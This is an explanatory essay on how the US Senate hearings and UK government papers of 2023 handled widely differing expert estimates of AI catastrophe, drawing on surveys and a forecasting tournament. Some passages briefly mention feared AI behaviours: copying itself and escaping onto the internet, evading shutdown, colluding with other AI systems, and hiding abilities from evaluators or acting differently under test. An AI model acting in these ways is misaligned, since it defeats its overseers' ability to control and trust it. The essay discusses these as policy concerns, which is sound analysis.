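# How governments and official reports handled divergent expert estimates of AI catastrophe

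## What experts estimated, and four ways a government can use the estimates

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning very many deaths or lasting damage to civilisation. The worst cases, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks. There is no agreed way to calculate how likely any of these outcomes is, and expert estimates range from almost zero to more than 50%.

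Governments encountered that disagreement in 2023. The US Senate held hearings on AI that year, and the UK government published papers on AI risk and hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which has had successive versions since 2024. The people who held these hearings and wrote these documents had to decide what, if anything, to say about how likely an AI catastrophe was, when well-informed people's estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. Most of the available estimates came from a series of surveys and one forecasting tournament.

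### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sent its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. The group asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. Answers varied widely, with 48% of respondents giving it at least 10% and 25% giving it zero.

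The 5% is conditional on very capable machines arriving. To clarify what respondents had in mind, the organisers also asked random subsets of them more directly about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The survey ran again in the autumn of 2023, this time with authors from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, and the same medians as in 2022. The paper came out in January 2024, so anyone drafting a government document in 2023 had only the 2022 results to cite.

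| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

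In 2023, 38% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. On the three extinction questions, between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

In the table, extinction through loss of control has a higher median than extinction from AI in general, even though it is one form of the latter and so cannot be more likely. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, because different people answered each version of the question, or that a vivid scenario might have felt more probable than a vague one. The gap appeared again a year later in much larger samples, which makes noise the weaker explanation.

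Wording can shift estimates far more than that. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how they were asked. The low answers came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Whether AI researchers' answers would shift as much is unknown.

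Critics have also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5% median as everyone else. This is decent evidence that such a bias did not produce the 5% median. Grace concedes, however, that because the question combines extinction with "disempowerment", nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to people dying.

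### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other dangers. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute released the results in July 2023 with *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

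Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for persuasive reasoning. They could not pay for accuracy about the year 2100, so for distant dates they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also used more precise definitions than AI Impacts had. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

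In Hadshar and the institute's write-up of the AI questions, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of AI extinction at 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters. Among all the tournament's experts, 42% told the organisers that they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, as did 9% of the superforecasters.

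Months of paid argument barely changed participants' estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, and less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already thought. For a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%.

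Newer work has not settled who was right. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 tournament questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters, who underestimated it more, had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts had given it 8.6%. But accuracy on these short-run questions showed no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so a government cannot use the scores to choose between the two groups' long-run estimates. The institute now polls a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey that asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused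 by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

### A statement without a number, and a number in Parliament

The best-known expert statement on AI risk in 2023 gave no estimate of the risk of extinction, so someone who put it at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, presented the single sentence, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

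During the Covid-19 pandemic, Toby Ord, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already given a UK parliamentary inquiry a table of existential risks over the next hundred years, in *Three lines of defence*. He put the risk from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, and the total at about 1 in 6. In a note above the table, he calls these "rough personal estimates" and warns that other experts will differ. In the one-page summary at the front, he gives only the total, "very roughly" one in six, and argues from it that better management of extreme risks has a high expected value. The proposed programme would have cost £8.26 million a year.

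Whether 1 in 10 is a high estimate depends on whom one counts as an expert. It would be extreme among superforecasters, but it was close to ordinary among the machine-learning researchers of 2022, nearly half of whom gave an extremely bad outcome at least that probability.

### Four grounds for precaution

A government can use these estimates to justify precaution in four ways. It can cite a tail estimate, a probability from the minority of experts at the high end, such as the tenth of researchers who answered 25% or more. It can cite a central estimate, a single figure for the middle of expert opinion, which is usually the median (here 5%). If it uses the mean instead, it should say so, because a few high answers can raise the mean. It can give a stated range, which shows how far the estimates spread without choosing one figure. Or it can make a not-ruled-out argument, which gives no probability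 and holds that action is justified because the evidence cannot exclude a catastrophe.

The choice can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile. Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%, the mean is 13.2% and the maximum is 50%. A proposed policy would cut the risk by a tenth and cost 1% of the value the catastrophe would destroy.

If L is the loss and p is its probability, the policy saves 0.1 × p × L on average and costs 0.01 × L, so it is worth its cost only if p is above 10%. It fails this test on the median estimate, where it saves 0.5% of L. It passes on the mean, where it saves 1.32%, and on the maximum, where it saves 5%. It passes on the mean only because one expert answered 50%. The mean of the other four answers is about 4%, which is below the threshold.

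If a government publishes only the range, the policy's savings could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5% of L. The cost falls within that range, so the government still needs a rule for choosing. The not-ruled-out argument establishes that p is above zero, but this would be equally true for a policy fifty times as expensive, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. A cheap enough policy avoids the problem. If removing the same tenth of the risk cost 0.005% of L, the savings would exceed the cost at any probability above 0.05%, and all five experts' estimates are above that.

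The invented policy breaks even at a probability of 10%, and the survey figures fall on both sides of that. The 2022 question about extremely bad outcomes had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%, so the policy would pass only on the mean. A year later the mean was 9%, and the policy would fail on both. The median on the question about loss of control is exactly 10%.

All of this assumes that a government should compare average savings with costs. A government that gives catastrophe more weight than the average does would accept the policy at a lower probability of catastrophe.

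### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not attempt the calculation. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is a base rate from past cases, which car insurers use, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is a trusted model, which physics helps to provide for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory exists of technological progress or of how societies will govern it. The third is personal judgment, and judgments vary widely. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less.

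Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't show whose estimates of rare events to trust. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, and exposing the flaw would take on the order of a hundred million scored forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. They suspect that the published estimates are too high, because AI research attracts people who expect AI to transform the world, and forecasting extinction attracts people who worry about it.

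Their objection is partly about legitimacy, because a state that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they could accept, and a guess is not one. High stakes make relying on a guess worse, since even a 1% risk can seem to justify halting AI development when billions of lives are at stake. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, which in the example above means the cheap policy. In October 2023, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* had expressed a milder doubt, calling quantitative forecasting "a limited tool".

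Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and then at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that nobody avoids estimating. She points out that "negligible" is itself an estimate, only a vaguer one. Anyone who wants policies to suit a range of estimates has to choose the range, and anyone who argues, as Narayanan and Kapoor also do, that restricting AI would increase the danger has to estimate by how much. Writing for AI Impacts, Grace likewise argues that a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it is already a bet on the size of its benefits and harms. In the worked example, a government that turns the policy down has acted as if the probability were below 10%, even if no official wrote a number down.

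This shows that a decision contains an implicit number, but not that a survey median is a good guide to what the number should be. Grace describes the survey results as rough estimates that justify dedicated analysis more than action on the exact figures. Numbers also aren't always clearer than words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by offering a 15% chance of doom as a sign of optimism.

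People still disagree about who must produce a justified estimate when nobody has one. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, because they are asking others to give something up. Someone who thinks unrestricted development is the bigger risk will put the burden on developers.

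## The US Senate hearings of 2023

Senators at a hearing pick a handful of witnesses, question them in turns of five or seven minutes and decide which answers to pursue. Survey researchers ask every respondent the same question and report how far the answers spread, but nobody at a hearing combines the witnesses' views into an estimate. Any impression of what experts believe therefore depends on who testified and what the senators asked.

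In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three hearings on AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Both men wanted the hearings to lead to legislation. Nine witnesses testified. In the official transcripts, no senator asks any of them how probable an AI catastrophe is, and no witness offers a figure aloud. No one mentions AI Impacts' survey of researchers, although the 2022 results were already public.

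The transcripts don't include everything the senators knew. Witnesses also filed written statements, and Blumenthal referred to private conversations with witnesses and to classified briefings he had received as a member of the Armed Services Committee. If anyone gave him a numerical estimate in those conversations or briefings, it wasn't part of the spoken argument.

### May: extinction becomes a question about jobs

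The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the transcript of the hearing on 16 May 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising the AI methods popular at the time.

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier writing, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was. Altman answered about jobs, saying that he expected a significant effect on employment, that it was very hard to predict, and that he was optimistic about the jobs that would follow. Montgomery talked about retraining.

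Marcus guessed that AI able to replace a large share of jobs might be 50 years off, but he did not believe that employment was Altman's worst fear. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," he said. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Hawley, who spoke next, asked about elections, and nobody asked Altman what he meant by "quite wrong" or how likely it was.

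Even so, the remark kept coming up in the hearings. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, repeated it later that morning to show how large a challenge Congress faced. In July another witness told the subcommittee that Altman had said things could go "terribly wrong". In September Blumenthal recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear, but then named only his own, mass unemployment, and not Altman's.

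John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, came closest to asking directly about extinction. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that there was "likely a berserk wing" of the AI community that could use the technology "to kill all of us". Then he asked what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Marcus wanted a drug-style safety review before wide release, a monitoring agency, and more safety research. Altman proposed independent audits, an agency to license the most capable systems, and tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto the internet.

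Kennedy called it "likely" that reckless people existed, but he didn't say how likely they were to succeed. He told the witnesses to take the danger as given, which got him concrete proposals quickly. But this also left the probability of the danger out of the discussion, and without it, no one could judge whether a proposal was worth its drawbacks.

Senators sometimes put the same question to every witness on a panel. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, asked each witness whether the country needed a new AI agency. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said she didn't think so, and Graham pressed her on it at some length. Hawley asked the same witnesses about a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Marcus, who had signed a public letter calling for one, said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and cared more about limiting mass deployment.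 Altman preferred safety standards to a fixed-length pause, and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

Blumenthal and Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, then dismissed the pause as unworkable because the rest of the world would not stop. They did so without considering the probability of catastrophe, which mattered most for a pause because it was the most drastic precaution anyone raised that day.

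Near the end of the hearing, Marcus observed that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was right to spend most of the time on current risks, but he also wanted time for the risks of more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal agreed that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, added for the record that he could see how sincere Altman's fears were. Hearings are good at producing this kind of evidence, which helps senators judge a witness but not the likelihood of catastrophe.

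### July: dates without probabilities

The hearing on 25 July, eight weeks after the extinction statement, dealt with catastrophe directly. Its transcript is also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Blumenthal opened by crediting them with "objective, fact-based views" of dangers that might include human extinction.

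They gave many figures, most of them about time.

| Witness | Figure given aloud | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2 to 3 years | Time until AI might supply every missing step for a large biological attack |
| Amodei | Longer, "but might not be a whole lot more" | Time until risks from truly autonomous models |
| Bengio | A few years to a couple of decades | Time until superhuman AI |
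| Bengio | "Maybe a factor of 100" | Possible cut in the probability of a rogue AI |
| Russell | From one in 10,000 years to one in 10 million | Tightening of the safety standard for major nuclear core accidents |

Amodei's estimate had the most work behind it. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that isn't available on Google or in textbooks. The study found that existing AI tools could fill in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them.

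Amodei's forecast covers only the arrival of the capability. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, one has to multiply the chance that the capability arrives by the chance that someone then uses it and by the chance that the attack gets past every defence and kills on a vast scale. Someone who expected the capability in 20 years could therefore think a catastrophe more likely than someone who was certain that Amodei was right about the date.

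Bengio was the only witness to quantify anything like the chance of disaster. "My calculations", he told Blumenthal, suggested that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI appearing by a factor of about 100, though not to zero. He gave no starting probability, and nobody asked him for one or asked how he had done the calculations. The benefit of regulation depends on that starting probability. If it is 10%, the cut removes 9.9 percentage points, but if it is 0.1%, the cut removes less than a tenth of a point. If a rogue AI would cause the full loss and regulation costs 1% of that loss, regulation breaks even at a starting probability of about 1%. That is between the median estimates of AI extinction given by the tournament's superforecasters and by its AI experts.

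Russell's figures came from nuclear power. As he remembered it, regulators had once required designers to show that a reactor would suffer a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and had since raised the requirement to once in a million years and then once in 10 million. He attributed this progress to a real scientific understanding of materials and designs, and said that AI researchers were in the "infant stages" of understanding their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor later objected to AI risk estimates on similar grounds, but Russell concluded that developers should have to prove their systems safe and that regulators should remove from the market any system that broke the rules.

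The hearing had no formal way of combining these views, so Blumenthal did it himself. On superhuman AI, he said, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away", and perhaps only a couple of years. But Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and Bengio later said that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that superhuman AI could take a couple of decades. Blumenthal had applied the shortest estimate to the most alarming capability and attributed the result to the whole panel.

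Nobody on the panel argued that catastrophe was unlikely. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero. A random draw of three respondents would have included at least one such person 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). The senators therefore could not tell from the panel's agreement how much experts in general agreed. Senators have no duty to choose witnesses at random, though, and three people who have worked on a danger may well be the right ones to ask about it.

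Blumenthal answered doubters with a story from Russell's written testimony. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and he was soon proved wrong. Blumenthal concluded that people had underestimated human ingenuity "again and again and again". This is a not-ruled-out argument. The story is a good reason not to treat an eminent scientist's "impossible" as a probability of zero, but it doesn't show what the probability should be, because it leaves out the dismissed predictions that never came true.

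Amodei's case for testing depended less on forecasts. He told Hawley that you could talk to an AI system and still not know whether it was safe, and that without tests "we're blind". A government that can't tell whether a risk is 0.1% or 20% has a lot to gain from a test that would narrow that range, and a sceptic can accept this too. Amodei also wanted a rule that no model could be released until it passed, which is harder to justify because it is more burdensome than testing alone and the tests were, by his own account, immature.

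### September: "science fiction, not reality"

On 12 September, the subcommittee heard from a sceptic, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia. He testified alongside Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Dally says some people fear that advanced models will become a general intelligence that escapes human control, but he calls this "science fiction, not reality."

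His reason was that AI is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output. He argued that the output can do no harm unless someone connects it to something dangerous, and that "humans will always decide how much decision-making power to cede". For critical uses, he wanted a person between the model's output and any serious harm.

Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. He said that many people shared the fear and that, with or without a factual basis, it was part of "the reality of human perception". He asked how they could counter that perception and also keep the fiction from becoming real. Dally explained again about keeping humans in the loop, and Blumenthal's time ran out. In July Blumenthal had called the witnesses' fears fact-based. Now that a witness had contradicted those fears, he defended acting on them partly because the public held them.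 Public fear is a reason for a government to reassure people, but it has no bearing on whether AI can escape control.

The subcommittee had already heard testimony that bore on Dally's argument. Marcus and Amodei had both discussed AutoGPT, software that turned chatbots into agents by connecting their outputs to the internet. Marcus said in May that it frightened him. Amodei said in July that it did not work very well yet but showed where things were heading. Russell had described his own research as the problem of keeping power "over entities more powerful than ourselves". Dally's claim that "humans will always decide" rules out that case by assumption.

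Other parts of Dally's testimony are also hard to reconcile with his reassurance. He told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, that no nation or company controlled a chokepoint, and that even very large models would fit on a USB drive. If so, anyone who obtains a copy of an AI system is among the humans who decide how much power to give it.

No senator raised any of this with Dally. Five of the seven senators present had also attended in July, but none of them asked him why Bengio and Russell were wrong, or asked Smith, who was at the same table, whether he agreed with Dally. Smith's position differed slightly from Dally's. He wanted to make sure that the threats people worried about "remain part of science fiction", and he called for emergency brakes on any AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid, which suggests he thought such threats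 were possible.

Both sides had commercial interests. Dally's company, Nvidia, sold the chips that AI companies needed, and he warned against rules that would push customers to foreign suppliers. Amodei ran a company that sold AI models and presented itself as more careful than its competitors. These interests are a reason to examine both arguments closely, but nobody compared the two directly.

### What the licensing framework rested on

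By the September hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for legislation. Under it, Blumenthal said, the government would license companies developing high-risk AI and set up an independent body to oversee them. It would also restrict exports to adversaries, require companies to be open about their models' limits, and make them liable for harm their products caused. Blumenthal said he could tie its proposals "to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others who have testified". In the hearings, the framework's support came from witnesses' recommendations, and neither senator defended it with a tail estimate, a central estimate or a stated range.

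Much of the regulation discussed at the hearings did not depend on an estimate of catastrophic risk. The senators argued most often that Congress had acted too late on social media and that the delay had harmed children. The liability rules addressed harms such as breaches of privacy and deepfakes, and did not depend on any view about extinction. Dally called runaway AI science fiction but still accepted licences for AI in high-risk sectors. Hartzog said little about catastrophe, and wanted to ban some uses, including biometric surveillance in public spaces, because of the harm they were already doing to people.

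The framework's proposal to license the most powerful models, however, depended mostly on future danger. Altman had told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, in May that the licences he had in mind were for the approach of artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do then. To support concern about that danger, the hearings had supplied only short timelines, a few vivid scenarios and the argument that experts have been wrong to rule things out before.

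The drawbacks of regulation came up repeatedly. Altman warned in May that a badly designed agency could slow American companies while China caught up, and Marcus that it could shut out small firms and leave the large ones in charge. In September Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked who would need a licence. Smith thought licences should usually cover deployment, much as aviation regulators certify an aircraft before airlines fly it. But he also imagined a university researcher building a small, cheap model that did only four things well, one of which was helping to create a new virus. Covering such a model would require a rule that went beyond the largest models and also applied to many harmless projects.

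How far to extend the licences therefore depended on how likely such a virus was and how much licensing would burden everyone else. Dally said that regulators should look at the consequences if a model went wrong, and compared a medical system with one that controls a building's temperature. This test ranks uses by how bad a failure would be, but doesn't consider how likely a failure is. Ossoff's next question was about international law.

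## The UK risk papers and the Bletchley Summit, October and November 2023

In late October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper and two annexes on the risks of "frontier AI", its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Unlike the senators, UK officials could consult dozens of experts over several months and settle the wording afterwards. The discussion paper and Annex A both cite AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Even so, none of the three documents contains a probability of an AI catastrophe.

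### Two groups of "many experts"

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* called the likelihood of losing control of AI "controversial". It said that many experts think the likelihood is "very low", and that some think worrying about it distracts from present harms. It also said that many experts consider loss of control "a real possibility", and that the loss could be permanent and catastrophic.

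This gives the range of views in words, but it is hard to use because "many" against "many" could mean an even split or nine to one. The two views are also compatible, since someone who put the probability at 2% could hold both.

The notes don't show how many experts hold each view. Note 248 supports the doubters with one magazine article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. The article is about which dangers deserve attention, so it supports the remark about distraction but doesn't show that many experts think the likelihood very low. Note 249 supports the worried side with public warnings by Hinton and Bengio, whom officials described as the most highly cited computer scientists of all time, and with the extinction statement, which more than 100 AI professors signed. That is better evidence of numbers, but the statement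 mentions extinction and not loss of control, so someone who feared an AI-designed pandemic could also have signed it.

AI Impacts' survey would have supported both sentences, since many respondents put the chance of catastrophe at zero and many put it at 10% or more. Officials used the survey only for its estimates of when human-level machine intelligence might arrive, and noted that critics had objected to its low response rate. They could have reported the answers about catastrophe with the same warning, and they didn't explain why they left those answers out.

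The discussion paper concludes that "regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". "These risks" include fraud, bias and disinformation, which were already happening. For loss of control, "regardless of likelihood" can't be literally true, because a risk with no chance of occurring would need no research. It makes more sense as an argument that research is inexpensive enough to be worth funding across most of the range of expert opinion. The same argument wouldn't justify a licensing requirement or a ban, which would cost far more.

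### Annex A: not ruled out, but "highly unlikely"

The UK Government Office for Science wrote Annex A after consulting more than 50 experts, including Hinton and Hassabis, between April and September 2023. It defined an existential risk as one of "human extinction or societal collapse", which is broader than most definitions because a society can recover from collapse. In the executive summary, the office wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if people misused it, failed to control it or built it with the wrong goals, but added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely."

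The office also wrote that for a catastrophe to happen, AI systems would need to outpace the safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. People can agree on this list and still disagree widely about the total risk. If each of the three has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8% (0.2³). If a system capable of one would certainly be capable of the others, the chance of all three is 20%, or 25 times as high.

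Annex A gives estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, but no figure for catastrophe appears in its text. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 put the date by which human-level AI was 50% likely between 2040 and 2068. The experts the office consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as humans at most cognitive tasks, and some answered never. The closest thing to a figure for catastrophe is in the references, which include an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell whose title is a question about whether half of AI researchers really believe in a "10% chance AI will kill us all".

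The office cited that essay on the weaknesses of surveys. It noted that surveys on AI progress since the early 1970s had used different questions and definitions, and that some had small samples, poor design or a risk of selection bias. It had similar doubts about quantitative forecasts, which can draw on too narrow a range of expertise and miss the effects of new laws, public attitudes or combinations of AI systems. These doubts don't fully explain why it gave no number for catastrophe, because they also apply to the dates it printed with a note that its own sample was not representative.

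The experts agreed more about which abilities to watch for. They were most worried by AI systems that could act autonomously, evade shutdown, cooperate with other AI systems, behave differently when they recognised that they were being tested, or improve themselves. There were no agreed tests for these abilities.

The office also argued that work on current harms would probably be good preparation for some future ones, and that focusing on unpredictable risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". This argument is persuasive for dangers that grow out of present ones, such as fraud and cyber-attacks, but less so for an AI system that evades shutdown, because reducing bias in today's models may teach developers little about preventing that.

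Annex A also has five scenarios for the year 2030:

- Open-source developers build autonomous AI agents, and some people use them for attacks.
- AI puts many people out of work.
- Fraud and other misuse overwhelm the authorities.
- A company launches what seems to be artificial general intelligence, and evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding its abilities from them.
- AI disappoints its investors.

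The office deliberately left out any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable" because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficulties. It also assumed that governments would not introduce new measures in the meantime. It stated that the scenarios were not predictions and gave them no probabilities. The fact that all five are troubling is therefore not evidence that a troubling future is likely. Only the fourth scenario raises the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, and it ends before anyone knows what the system will do.

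### What "highly unlikely" could mean

The other annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, draws partly on intelligence assessments. It includes the probability yardstick, a scale that ties phrases to percentages so that readers interpret them the same way.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
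| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Officials used these phrases throughout Annex B. They judged that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would "almost certainly" help less skilled attackers, and that it was "unlikely" to automate computer hacking fully by 2025. They looked no further ahead than 2025 because the technology was changing so fast, and they did not discuss existential risk.

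The same yardstick appears near the end of Annex A, but the Government Office for Science never stated that its own wording followed it. Some of its sentences seem to, such as the one calling it "almost certain" that frontier models will become more capable. However, the office used "highly unlikely" to summarise what many outside experts thought, and later in the document it described the same opinion as "very low likelihood", which is not one of the yardstick's terms.

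If the yardstick applies, these experts put the risk at 10% to 20%. That would make the doubters more worried than the median AI researcher of 2022, at 5%, and the tournament's median superforecaster, at 0.38%. It is much more plausible that they meant something like 1% or less, but an official used to the yardstick could reasonably read the sentence as 10% to 20%. The difference matters because the policy in the earlier worked example breaks even at 10%. It is worth its cost almost anywhere in the yardstick's range, but at 1% it costs ten times what it saves.

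The yardstick's term for a 1% risk is "remote chance". Using it would have removed the ambiguity, but the lowest band doesn't distinguish between 5%, 0.38% and one in a million.

### Sunak's case for acting

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented the papers to the public on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that terrorists and criminals might misuse AI and that, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted the extinction statement, but also told people not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

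He gave two reasons for acting anyway. However uncertain and unlikely these risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious". And when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act".

Sunak's argument about consequences multiplies a small probability by a large loss, without giving a figure for either. Taken alone, it would justify acting against any imaginable disaster. He chose this one because AI developers had warned of it, so his case depends heavily on how good their warnings are as evidence. In Annex A, the Government Office for Science had cautioned that AI companies need investors to believe in the power of their models, and that this was "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said. Sunak also distrusted the companies, at least on safety, and said that the country should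 not rely on them "marking their own homework". Believing a company's warnings but not its reassurances is defensible, because a warning invites regulation, but a warning that a product might become superintelligent also advertises the product. University researchers such as Bengio had less commercial interest in the technology, so their warnings would have supported the argument better.

Sunak responded modestly, announcing an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models. It would build on a taskforce in which the government had already invested £100 million. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. In Washington, Blumenthal and Hawley had already responded to equally imprecise claims about likelihood by proposing compulsory licences.

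Sunak therefore used uncertainty as a reason both to test AI and to postpone legislation. The two are compatible if tests can reduce the uncertainty before the danger arrives. If the danger arrives sooner, waiting does harm, and the expected harm depends on how likely the danger is, for which he gave no probability.

### What the summit kept

On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration recognises the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. It does not mention extinction, give any likelihood or record that many experts doubted the danger. As with the extinction statement, people with very different estimates could accept the wording. The commitments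 were also light enough to need little more than a possibility of harm to justify them, since the participants promised only to identify shared risks, study them together and develop policies that could differ from country to country.

Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the summit's roundtable on loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of summaries that it published as host and not as its own policy, participants thought that current models posed no existential risk. They also thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control. The roundtable summary then repeats, almost word for word, Annex A's sentence about "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. It replaces the sentence about the many experts who thought such a threat highly unlikely with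 a remark that AI researchers are actively discussing the question.

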